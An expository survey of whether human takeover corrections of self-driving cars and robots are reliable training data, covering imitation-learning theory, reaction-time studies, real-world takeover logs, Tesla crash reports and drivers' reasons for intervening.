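# How reliable human takeover corrections are as training signals for autonomous vehicles and robots

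## How a takeover becomes training data

Many self-driving cars and robots learn to act from recordings of people, and a person often supervises them while they run. This supervisor may be an ordinary driver, a safety driver in a test car, a remote operator or someone at the controls of a robot arm. When the supervisor takes control from the system (a takeover, or "intervention" in much of the literature), developers often use the recording to train the system's next version. They usually treat the supervisor as an expert who stepped in at the right moment and did the right thing, an assumption that has to be tested against evidence.

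Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019), in *HG-DAgger*, taught a real car to weave between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road. A policy is the learned rule by which a vehicle or robot chooses its next action from what it senses. The car's policy received seven numbers (position, heading, speed, and distances to the lane edges and to the nearest obstacles) and issued a steering angle and a speed. A driver who could see the simulated road sat at an extra wheel and pedals. If the car approaches an obstacle without changing lanes, the driver takes control just by turning the wheel, steers into the free lane, and presses a button to hand control back. A full log of the episode contains the policy's commands before the takeover, the time of the takeover, the driver's commands and the sensor readings at each step, and the time control returned to the policy. The correction is what the driver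 did between taking control and handing it back.

Cars on public roads produce similar records, and whole fleets can collect them. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) uses 20-second clips from cars with driver assistance, each centered on the moment the log shows the automation switching off. The driver may already have been steering or braking before then, so even the logged time of the takeover can be wrong.

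### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to learn from people, behaviour cloning, involves no takeovers. A person demonstrates the whole task, and a supervised-learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the person's action from the observation. Its weakness is that the person and the policy end up in different situations. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) met this problem in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, when they trained a small drone to fly between trees. A pilot turns away from trees early, so most of the recorded examples show straight flight with trees to the side. The learned controller makes small errors that leave it heading for a tree at closer range than the pilot ever did, and it then needs a hard turn that does not appear in the data. This problem is called compounding error because errors lead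 to unfamiliar inputs, which lead to more errors.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Let J be the expected total cost of a run of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy departs from the human's action in the situations that the human visits. Then

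J(cloned) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

The square arises because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, and after that it may go wrong at each of up to T remaining steps. At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has T = 600. An error rate of one in a thousand then allows an extra cost of up to 360, when the highest possible cost for the whole drive is 600. More recordings of good driving may not help. In a racing game that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used as a test, the cloned controller did not improve with more data because the laps were nearly all alike.

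Later theory revised the claim that error grows with the square of the run's length, but the problem remains for machines that move. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the growth is only linear when cloning uses the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. In their simulated walking robot, longer runs did no extra harm. But the proof requires a very strict kind of agreement with the expert, and Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that no learner can attain it when actions are continuous, as steering angles and joint positions are. They constructed control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the run, even though the physical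 system is stable. This result does not rule out success for policies that commit to several actions at a time or sample from a richer distribution, and demonstrations with enough spread also avoid the problem. Because a better learning algorithm alone is not enough, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) changes how the policy executes its actions and how people collect the data, which can also be changed by adding corrections.

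### Labels from a person who is not in control

DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed, collects data where the policy itself goes. A first policy learns from demonstrations. It then drives, and for every situation it reaches the expert supplies the action that they would have taken. The algorithm adds these pairs to all earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats. In the racing game the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. The bound becomes

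J(DAgger) ≤ J(human) + u × T × ε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the error rate of the best available policy over all the situations that the successive policies visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human drives from then on. When the human can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 5 and an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit on the extra cost of the one-minute drive is about 3, plus the constant, compared with 360 for cloning. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, since the pooled situations include awkward ones and ε′ may well exceed ε. If the human cannot recover from an error, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also notes that the result assumes the learner can reach a low loss at the visited states.

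Both bounds have J(human) on the right-hand side, so they limit how much worse the policy can be than the person, whether that person drives well or badly. Foster and colleagues write that their expert is "an arbitrary policy, and is not assumed to be optimal". If the person brakes late, a policy that brakes equally late meets the guarantee. DAgger's bound also assumes that each label is the action the person would really take. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) calls this the "clean expert setting" and proves separate results for experts whose feedback contains noise.

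The drone labels were noisy. While the policy flew, the pilot moved a joystick whose commands were logged but not sent to the drone. The pilot could easily choose left or right, but had trouble judging how far to move the joystick without seeing the drone respond, and often moved it too far. The labels also came late because the pilot had to react to whatever the drone did. Ross and colleagues added a line to the camera image to show where the joystick was pointing, and replayed the video at a third of its speed so that the pilot could label afterwards. They also let the pilot take over, but only to prevent crashes.

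In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then extended this set in two ways: with 40 more demonstrations, or by labelling 40 runs of the learned policy with a mouse while watching the video at half speed. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained with labels. Part of the gap may arise because the robot's mistakes led to positions that call for harder manoeuvres. In a follow-up that better isolates the human contribution, five of the students drove the robot again and then tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between their commands and their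 labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for the arm's extension. People's labels evidently describe a different policy from the one they follow at the controls, and DAgger learns from the labels.

### Letting the person take over

Kelly and colleagues built HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) on this diagnosis. People steer well when they feel the effect of their steering, so the person should have either full control or none. DAgger's optional mixed mode violates this principle because a weighted coin toss decides at each step whether the human's action or the policy's reaches the machine. To a driver, this feels like a wheel that responds late. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty of giving corrective input to the constant switching. In HG-DAgger, the policy runs until the supervisor judges the situation unsafe, takes over, brings the machine back to a safe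 state and returns control. Only the steps under human control enter the dataset.

In the car experiment, all methods started from a policy cloned on 10,000 labels and then added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. On five obstacle layouts, the policy trained by further cloning left the road six times and collided once. DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that the road test was too small to carry much statistical weight. In their simulations, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. They suspect that the driver's labels got worse, but they did not test this directly. Their explanation is plausible given the drone and student examples.

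The method is still in use. RLinf's *Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, a guide to a robot-learning toolkit, applies it to current pretrained models on a robot arm and saves only the expert's steps for training. *HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the real-robot baseline for a new method.

### The gate and the correction

With the switch in the person's hands, two separate human judgements shape the data. One is the gate, g, the supervisor's rule for when to take over: g(x) = 1 if the supervisor considers situation x unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The other is the corrective policy, the rule for what to do once in control. The machine executes

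action = g(x) × human(x) + (1 − g(x)) × learned(o)

Since g is either 0 or 1, either the person or the policy has full control at any moment. The person responds to the full situation x, while the policy has only its observation o, so a driver may brake for a reason that appears nowhere in the training input. The formula also makes the gate depend only on the present situation, but people need time to notice, decide and move, so their gate reflects what they saw a little earlier. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

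A takeover log therefore records three signals: when the person acted, what they did, and when they did nothing. HG-DAgger trains its policy only on what the person did. Kelly and colleagues used the timing in a separate calculation. Their policy was an ensemble of neural networks, and at each takeover they recorded how much the networks disagreed. They used the average over the last quarter of the takeovers as a danger threshold. Simulated runs that began below it had about a twelfth of the collision rate of runs that began above it. So the timing of takeovers carried information about risk, at least from a driver whose only task was to watch for parked cars. Other methods also treat the absence of a takeover as approval.

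### The expert assumption

Treating a correction as an expert demonstration amounts to assuming four things about the supervisor:

- The takeover is prompt: almost no time passes between the system's first error and the moment the person takes control.
- It is needed: had the person done nothing, the system's own plan would have led to an unacceptable result.
- The correction is near-optimal: from the situation at the takeover, no other course of action would have done clearly better.
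- The supervisor is consistent: the same situation produces the same decision to take over and the same actions, on any day and with any supervisor.

These can fail separately. A driver may brake flawlessly but too late, or take over promptly and smoothly from a car that was about to make the same manoeuvre. More data usually compensates for random errors, but not for a delay that all supervisors share. In a simulated grid world, Laskey and colleagues replaced labels with random ones 30% of the time, and the learners still reached the expert's performance, though they needed more data.

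*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies the assumption in a large system. Its robot folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso using a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robot learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by expert operators. Each round of box assembly supplied 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections; for espresso the numbers were 414 and 429. A value function, or critic, estimates from the images how many steps remain until success. If an action improves this estimate by more than a set threshold, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". About 40% of the robot's own data usually passes the threshold. At run time the robot is given the positive label, which steers it towards the better actions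 in its training data.

Amin and colleagues exempt human corrections from this test and mark every corrective action as positive, regardless of the critic's estimate. They found this useful in practice, and call it "reasonable if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". Later in the paper, they write that "even expert human operators cannot guarantee a consistent quality of interventions". They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and the robot improves its speed and finer details through its own practice. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they used no corrections, since a robot that works nearly as fast as the expert is hard to correct.

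The full method more than doubled the number of successful espressos and mixed laundry items per hour, and roughly halved failures. Those gains came from corrections and autonomous attempts together, and T-shirt folding throughput rose about 50% without corrections, so the results do not show how good the corrections were. Labeling every correction as positive treats clumsy ones the same as skilled ones. This may do little harm with trained operators, but the critic could have graded the corrections instead. Han and colleagues follow a similar rule for people who demonstrate with a handheld gripper. A learned estimator grades the original demonstrations, but every human segment added to the policy's training data after that counts as positive, however clumsy.

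## How quickly and how well drivers take control

Researchers have timed takeovers in well over a hundred experiments because carmakers need to know how much warning a driver must have before the automation disengages. In most of these experiments, the car requests the takeover with a chime or message. The driver in the HG-DAgger experiment got no request and turned the wheel when the situation looked unsafe. Most of the evidence on reaction times therefore comes from a different kind of takeover than the kind HG-DAgger learns from.

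### Takeovers with and without a request

Measuring a reaction time requires a known starting point. When the car asks the driver to take over, the log records the times of the request and the driver's first input, and the interval between them is the takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, count only the first conscious input. Researchers usually detect it when the steering wheel has turned more than 2° or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. Some experiments measure from the known onset of a critical event instead of a request.

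When a driver takes over without being asked, the log contains no request from which to measure takeover time. The driver may have watched a problem develop for several seconds or may have just looked up. Developers would like to know the takeover delay, the time from the system's first error to the takeover, but someone has to decide afterwards when that error occurred. Takeover time can't replace this measure because it leaves out the time between the error and the request. If a car drifts for four seconds before it issues a request and the driver takes over two seconds later, the takeover time is two seconds but the takeover delay is six. A driver who sees trouble coming may also take over before the system has made any error.

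The same difficulty arises in the laboratory when the driver has two things to react to. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) excluded 16 publications for this reason. In one excluded experiment, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the car requested a takeover, so some could act before the request. Ordinary supervised driving is more like that experiment than the ones the paper included.

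### Takeover time in 129 studies

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These means averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds between experimental conditions. Takeover times also vary among drivers within a condition. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

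They analysed the collection in three ways. A within-study analysis compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as with and without a phone in the hand, so the differences can be interpreted as causal. A between-study analysis correlated 18 features of the experiments with mean times across the whole collection. This uses far more data, but experiments that differ in one feature usually differ in others too. A mixed-effects model combined the two approaches by giving each study its own baseline.

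In experiments that compared drivers with and without a takeover request, the request shortened takeover time by 0.58 seconds on average. Across experiments, however, takeover times were longer in those with a request (2.75 seconds) than in those without one (2.40 seconds). The experiments with requests tended to involve more advanced automation and to give drivers something else to do, and both are associated with slower takeovers.

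| Condition | Change within the same experiment | Averages across all studies | Model estimate (baseline 2.15 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | 2.25 s at high urgency, 3.95 s at low urgency | 3.43 s at low urgency |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | 2.54 s without, 3.61 s with | 2.71 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not among the 18 features | not in the model |

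The baseline in the last column is an urgent situation with no other traffic to consider, an audible request, and a driver who is looking away from the road but holding nothing. If the driver has to watch the road throughout, as a supervisor does, the model's estimate falls from 2.15 to 1.62 seconds.

Drivers take longer to take control when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast people can intervene from how fast they want to, and suggest that drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. They found no consistent effect of age, even though older people have slower reflexes, which fits an explanation based on how fast drivers want to intervene. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had 5 seconds available and 2.89 seconds when they had 7. They used about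 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting and had the other 1.2 for the manoeuvre.

A developer therefore cannot correct a log by moving every takeover two or three seconds earlier, because the correct adjustment depends on the situation. The largest adjustments are also the hardest to estimate, because takeover times varied more in conditions with a longer mean time (the correlation between mean and standard deviation was 0.82). Liang and colleagues add that the distributions usually have a long tail of slow responders.

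Practice also affects takeover time. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so the overall average includes drivers who had taken over minutes earlier. Drivers who could anticipate the request were also about half a second faster. A safety driver who takes over many times in a shift probably resembles these participants more closely than does a car owner who has not had to take over for weeks. The 2.72-second average also leaves out anyone who failed to respond, because there was no time to record.

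Records from real cars suggest faster responses. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the figure from the mostly simulated studies. They think this suggests that the two settings can give very different results. But the four manufacturers' own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so the setting is probably not the only difference.

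### Fast takeovers and rough control

Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, when the correction begins. A 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies, limited to takeovers after a request, found that shorter takeover times were associated with higher peak acceleration, both along the road and sideways, more variation in lane position, and a moderate increase in crashes. This link matters more for training data than any average reaction time, because a policy trained by behaviour cloning copies the driver's steering and braking.

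There are at least two explanations for the link. Zhang and colleagues point out that short takeover times typically occur in urgent situations, which may call for an evasive manoeuvre. If so, the emergency causes both the quick reaction and the hard braking, and the hard braking may be the right response. Liang and colleagues emphasise haste more. Drivers with too little time to understand the scene make what the review calls a "rush control" response, and some overreact. Correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both are probably true of some takeovers.

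If a driver brakes hard because of the emergency, the action is a good example of what to do two seconds from a collision, but a poor one of what to do at five seconds, when gentle braking would have been enough. If the driver brakes hard out of haste, the action is a poor example even for the moment it happened. In both cases, a developer who keeps only the quickest takeovers to satisfy the assumption that drivers respond promptly will probably end up with a larger share of the roughest corrections.

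The two meta-analyses disagree about some causes of delay. In the newer one, urgent requests were associated with takeover times 36.7% longer, and each step up in traffic volume with times 10.8% shorter. Zhang and colleagues instead found that high urgency shortened takeovers and that having to take other road users into account lengthened them. The analyses may disagree about urgency partly because they define it differently. Zhang and colleagues rated the urgency of the situation, mainly by the time left before a collision, rather than how urgent the request sounded. Both find that drivers take longer when they have more time, though the newer estimate is small, at 1.8% per extra second. Because the analyses disagree about even the direction of some effects, it would be unwise to use either set of coefficients to estimate how late a particular driver was.

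Longer warnings seem to improve the driving that follows, up to a point. According to Liang and colleagues, they lead to steadier control and fewer accidents, but very long warnings add little, and drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Recommended warning times in the experiments reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds. A supervisor who has to notice the problem unaided is not guaranteed any warning.

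### Super Cruise and the seconds after a request

Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers’ Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, recorded requested takeovers on real roads. They lent 14 Boston-area drivers a Cadillac for a month each. The car had Super Cruise, which steers and controls speed on mapped highways and lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. Over 5,514 miles with the system on, it disengaged 265 times, about once every 21 miles. The reasons included system failures, construction zones and drivers who accelerated beyond what the car's cruise control could handle. The number of disengagements per driver ranged from 0 to 52.

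The researchers analysed the 187 events in which the cameras showed the driver's eyes and hands and the system had been on for at least ten seconds. In 89% of these events the car kept controlling its speed, so the driver had to take over only the steering. Drivers took 2.4 seconds to do so with no hands on the wheel and 1.8 seconds with at least one hand on it.

The drivers' attention took much longer to settle. In the five seconds before the request, 83% of glances went to the road and 8% to the instrument panel. In the five seconds after it, 68% went to the road and 27% to the instrument panel. Drivers also shifted their gaze 44% more often, mostly back and forth between the road and the instruments. Gershon and colleagues think the drivers were probably looking for the reason for the request or checking what the car was still doing. A fuller analysis of the same events found that the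 drivers' hands had settled on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but their glances began to return to normal only after 6.1 seconds.

A typical driver kept dividing attention between the road and the dashboard for about four seconds after starting to steer. A log would include those seconds in the correction. The study tracked eyes and hands but did not assess the car's path, so it can't show whether the steering suffered. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers with clean driving records, and Super Cruise keeps the car centred in its lane until the driver steers, which makes taking over less urgent. A different dashboard might well have drawn fewer glances.

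### Takeovers that drivers start themselves

The most extensive evidence on takeovers without a request comes from Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, which covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. About two thirds involve the carmaker's own assistance system, and the rest openpilot, a driver-assistance program that owners can add to their cars. In most of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light or sign, which does not necessarily mean the system had made a mistake. Wang and Zhou removed these clips and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or kept following another car.

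With no request to measure from, Wang and Zhou used the moment at which the assistance switched off as their reference point. They then calculated

lead = time of switch-off − time of first braking or steering

When drivers braked or steered, they had begun to do so while the assistance was still on in 65.6% of cases. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, less than two frames of the accompanying video, and it depends partly on how each car's software decides to switch off. This lead is usually too short to matter when labelling who was in control, but it does not measure the driver's reaction time or how long the driver had been watching the problem.

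Wang and Zhou also examined whether the situation improved once the driver had control, using time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. Across takeovers that involved braking, average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after switch-off. The researchers counted a conflict as over when time to collision had returned to its earlier level, or the gap had stopped closing, for at least a second. They estimated that this took a median of 2.1 seconds and that about a quarter of the conflicts lasted more than five.

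A falling time to collision does not by itself mean that the driver responded badly. With s for the gap, c for the closing speed and b for how much harder the driver's car is braking than the car ahead, Wang and Zhou derive

change in time to collision per second = −1 + s × b / c²

Suppose the gap (s) is 20 metres and the closing speed (c) is 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. The time to collision starts to rise only when the braking deceleration (b) exceeds c²/s, which here is 1.25 metres per second squared. A driver who has just touched the brake may be well below that. Some of the worsening therefore happens because braking takes time to build up, and some may happen because the car ahead is slowing down. It is also impossible to tell from the recordings what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

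Drivers generally braked harder than the situation required. The minimum deceleration is c²/(2s), or about 0.6 metres per second squared in the example, if the car ahead holds its speed and braking begins instantly. Neither condition usually holds on a road, so the extra braking could be a sensible margin, compensation for a late start, or overbraking. Drivers braked harder when the gap was closing faster, which suggests they matched their response to the danger. In a separate set of 323 takeovers with rapid closing, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 metres per second squared, and 17% exceeded 5. That set came from a search for extreme events that used hard braking as one of its criteria, so it doesn't represent typical takeovers.

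The regularity of drivers' braking gives the expert assumption some support. Wang and Zhou fitted a simple formula to 822 takeovers in which the driver kept following the same car. In the formula, braking is proportional to looming, which is how fast the gap is closing relative to its length, with adjustments for speed and distance. For drivers not included in the fit, the formula reproduced the gap over the next five seconds with a typical error of 1.34 metres, given the actual motion of the car ahead. These corrections therefore follow a pattern that a policy could learn. However, the formula describes an average driver, and it would fit a common habit of braking late just as well as good driving.

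Wang and Zhou also applied the formula to the seconds before the takeover, to compare the assisted car's driving with what a human driver would have done. Each 0.01 per second by which looming exceeded the human reference raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second by about 20%. Adding this comparison to their statistical model only slightly improved its ability to distinguish intervals with a takeover from those without, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The timing of a takeover therefore gives some information about how the system was driving, but most of that information was already available from speeds and distances.

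### When the human input is the problem

In the cases above, drivers were responding, well or badly, to something the automation did or failed to do. But in two Texas crashes in 2026, the human input appears to have been the main problem.

The first crash happened in Katy on June 19. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Tesla Model 3 on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates but leaves the driver responsible. The street ended at a junction where through traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a person inside. Data from the car indicated that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. According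 to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), the driver had told the authorities that the car was in self-driving mode, and was arrested for manslaughter. Both accounts can be true, since the system was engaged and the driver overrode it. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these findings in July, and the data do not show why the driver pressed the pedal.

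No developer would knowingly train a policy on this recording. But a brief press of the wrong pedal on an empty road could go unnoticed, because nothing afterwards would prompt anyone to look at it, and a rule that counts every human action as good would keep it. It might not be logged as a takeover either, because pressing the accelerator switches the assistance off in some cars but only overrides it temporarily in others. Wang and Zhou left the accelerator out of their timing measure for this reason.

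In the other crash, in Houston in May, a remote operator drove a Tesla robotaxi into a tree stump. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes Tesla's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. While receiving remote support, it "entered a grassy slope" and then hit the stump. The car had been moving at 2 miles per hour, and nobody was hurt, according to 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the filing on a Chinese financial site.

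This was the third crash that Tesla had reported with a remote operator at the controls, and the first for which it listed the operator as remote. In its other reports, it had left that field blank or listed someone inside the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one of the earlier crashes, which happened in Austin in July 2025. The safety monitor in the car asked for help, and the remote operator who took over sped up, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence. The remote operators' job was to get cars out of trouble, and they had asked for or received control in the ordinary way. The filings also show that a record can be unclear about who was driving, which matters to anyone trying to separate human corrections from the policy's own actions.

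These cases show that a human takeover can make things worse, but not how often it does. Crash reports leave out remote manoeuvres that ended well and bad corrections that happened to hit nothing. Counting more crashes would not fill that gap. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that it believes involved driver assistance, according to The Express Tribune's *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026), but that total does not separate driver errors from car errors.

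### What simulators can show about the actions to copy

Crashes and near-crashes are rare and dangerous to stage, so most controlled evidence on takeovers comes from simulators. In a simulator, researchers can put many drivers in the same situation and change one thing at a time. They can also rerun the situation with the automation left on to see whether the takeover was needed, which no recording from a real road allows.

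Simulators measure the size of an effect less well than its direction. Zhang and colleagues caution that people who face no physical danger may have less reason to hurry, and that simulated times may not match real ones even if the direction of an effect is correct. In their collection, more realistic simulators did not give clearly different times. The averages were 2.67, 2.84 and 2.57 seconds from the least to the most realistic group. But only five of the 129 studies used a real car, so this comparison is mostly between simulators.

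Errors in the size of a driver's response matter more when a policy copies the exact steering and braking than when a researcher only wants to know whether phones slow drivers down. In a simulator that does not move, the driver brakes without feeling the car slow down, much as the drone pilot had to label without seeing the drone respond. Many studies also publish only the average time to the first input. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to release the time for each event and to report measures such as peak acceleration, so that others can judge the quality of the takeover as well as its speed.

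Simulator results are therefore more useful for deciding which recorded corrections to trust less, such as those made by a driver who was holding a phone or had very little time, than for working out what the driver should have done.

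## Which takeovers show that the system was wrong

After deciding how far to trust a driver's steering and braking, a developer still has to decide whether the takeover points to a fault in the policy. There are four cases, depending on whether the system's plan was acceptable and whether the supervisor took over.

| | Supervisor takes over | Supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| System's plan was unacceptable | Needed takeover | Missed takeover |
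| System's plan was acceptable | Unneeded takeover | Justified silence |

A log records whether the supervisor took over, but not whether the system's plan was acceptable. Developers assume that every takeover was needed when they train on all corrections, and that the supervisor caught every unacceptable plan when they treat the absence of a takeover as approval.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly the assumption about takeovers can fail. Suppose a car drives 10,000 short road segments and makes an error in 100 of them. The driver catches 90 of the errors, but also takes over in 2% of the other 9,900 segments, which adds 198 takeovers. Only 90 of the 288 logged takeovers, or 31%, mark an error. The 10 errors the driver missed are among the 9,712 segments without a takeover and are treated as approved driving.

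Let e be the share of segments with an error, h the share of errors at which the driver takes over, and f the share of error-free segments in which the driver takes over anyway. Then

share of takeovers that mark an error = h × e / (h × e + f × (1 − e))

The takeovers in the example are still informative. A segment picked at random has a 1% chance of containing an error, compared with 31% for a segment with a takeover and about 0.1% for one without. But because errors are rare, even a small f produces more unneeded takeovers than needed ones, and the unneeded share grows as the system improves. If errors fall to 10 in 10,000 segments and the driver behaves as before, only about 4% of takeovers mark an error. Real drivers would probably take over less often from a better car, which would help, but they might also watch it less closely.

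### Why drivers take over

How the car moves after a takeover gives a clue to why the driver took over. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) analysed 214 takeovers from Super Cruise and 525 from Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control, made by 16 men on everyday trips. They grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the next ten seconds. In the largest group, which contained 143 Super Cruise and 324 Autopilot takeovers, drivers took over at about 63 mph on average and then made only small changes in speed and direction.

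For each system, about 40% of takeovers came within a minute of the car leaving the highway, although the Super Cruise figure is based on the 140 events with location data. A driver who wants to exit has a reason to take over even when the car is driving well. Exits also explain some of the takeovers with strong braking. When an exit followed a takeover of this kind, it typically came about 15 seconds later.

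The needed takeovers are more likely to be in the smaller groups, in which drivers accelerated hard or made sharp steering movements after following another car slowly and closely. Yang and colleagues attribute most of these takeovers to unwanted behaviour by the automation, such as strong braking. These groups made up 9% of takeovers for Super Cruise and 15% for Autopilot. The figures only roughly indicate how many takeovers were needed, because a driver who corrects a dangerous drift with a touch of the wheel would be in the largest group, and a driver may accelerate out of impatience.

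*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm et al., 2024) collected drivers' reasons for intervening. Seventeen Porsche employees each commuted for a week in a car that controlled its own speed but left the steering to them. It used map data, a camera that reads speed-limit signs, and sensors that track the car ahead. After each intervention, the driver recorded a voice note about the situation, the reason and what they had wanted the car to do. The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes. This count includes times when they used a lever to change the set speed, which many logs would not treat as takeovers.

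| Reason | Share of interventions (each driver weighted equally) | Most common example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | Changing speed on a straight road |
| Traffic that the function was not built to handle | 27.7% | Braking where the driver had to give way |
| Wrong input from sensors or map | 12.3% | Correcting for a vehicle ahead that the sensors had missed or misjudged |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% | Accidental input or missing explanation |

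In about 85% of the speed changes on straight roads, the driver wanted to exceed the legal limit, so these takeovers do not show that the system was wrong to obey it.

Whether the traffic cases count as needed takeovers depends on what the system is designed to do. Porsche did not design this function to stop at red lights, so its developers learn nothing new when a driver brakes at one. Failing to stop would be a serious error, however, for a policy that is supposed to drive unaided. The share of interventions that were needed is 40% if both the traffic cases and the wrong inputs count as system errors, and 12% if only the wrong inputs do.

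Even a necessary takeover may not reveal a fault in the policy. If the map gives a speed limit that is too low, the policy may respond correctly to wrong information. Fixing the map is better than training the policy on the driver's correction, which could teach it to ignore correct limits.

These shares probably do not apply to professional safety drivers. The commuters knew their routes, had used the function before and had instructions to intervene whenever they felt the need. Speed was also the only aspect of the driving they could disagree with.

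Interviews reveal reasons for takeovers that a speed-control study would miss. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users, 82% of whom had both Autopilot and FSD Beta, an earlier release of Full Self-Driving. They sometimes took over because of system errors, such as steering towards adjacent traffic or running a red light. But some also took over because they were in a hurry, they wanted to drive, a passenger was uncomfortable or the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other drivers.

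Anticipated failure is the hardest reason to classify. The driver doubts that the car can manage a manoeuvre and takes over before the car attempts it, so nobody finds out whether it could have. The interviews cannot show how common this is. Nordhoff and De Winter also recruited through online Tesla communities, whose members may be keener than most owners to test the system's limits.

### What a preference is worth

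An unneeded takeover can still be useful. If a driver speeds up at the same roundabout every morning, the car could learn to take that roundabout faster. In the commuting study, drivers who intervened more times per minute were less satisfied with the function (a rank correlation of −0.60), and all 17 said that having to intervene less would make them more satisfied. The correlation was not statistically significant for traffic situations outside the function's scope, perhaps because drivers did not expect it to handle them.

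In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) built a version of the speed-control function that learns from such interventions. They tested it in a moving simulator with 43 regular users of driver assistance, on a winding 4.5-kilometre rural road. Each person first used the standard function for two drives in which they could intervene and one in which they could not. They then did the same with the adaptive version, which had already learned from one of their earlier drives and updated its speed along the route after each new drive. For pedal inputs, it allowed for the driver reacting late and then chose a speed halfway between the driver's and its own.

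Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and satisfaction with the speeds rose from 3.06 to 4.14. Six people preferred the standard version overall. Several drivers said their main reason was that the adaptive version did not explain what it was doing, even though they liked its speeds better.

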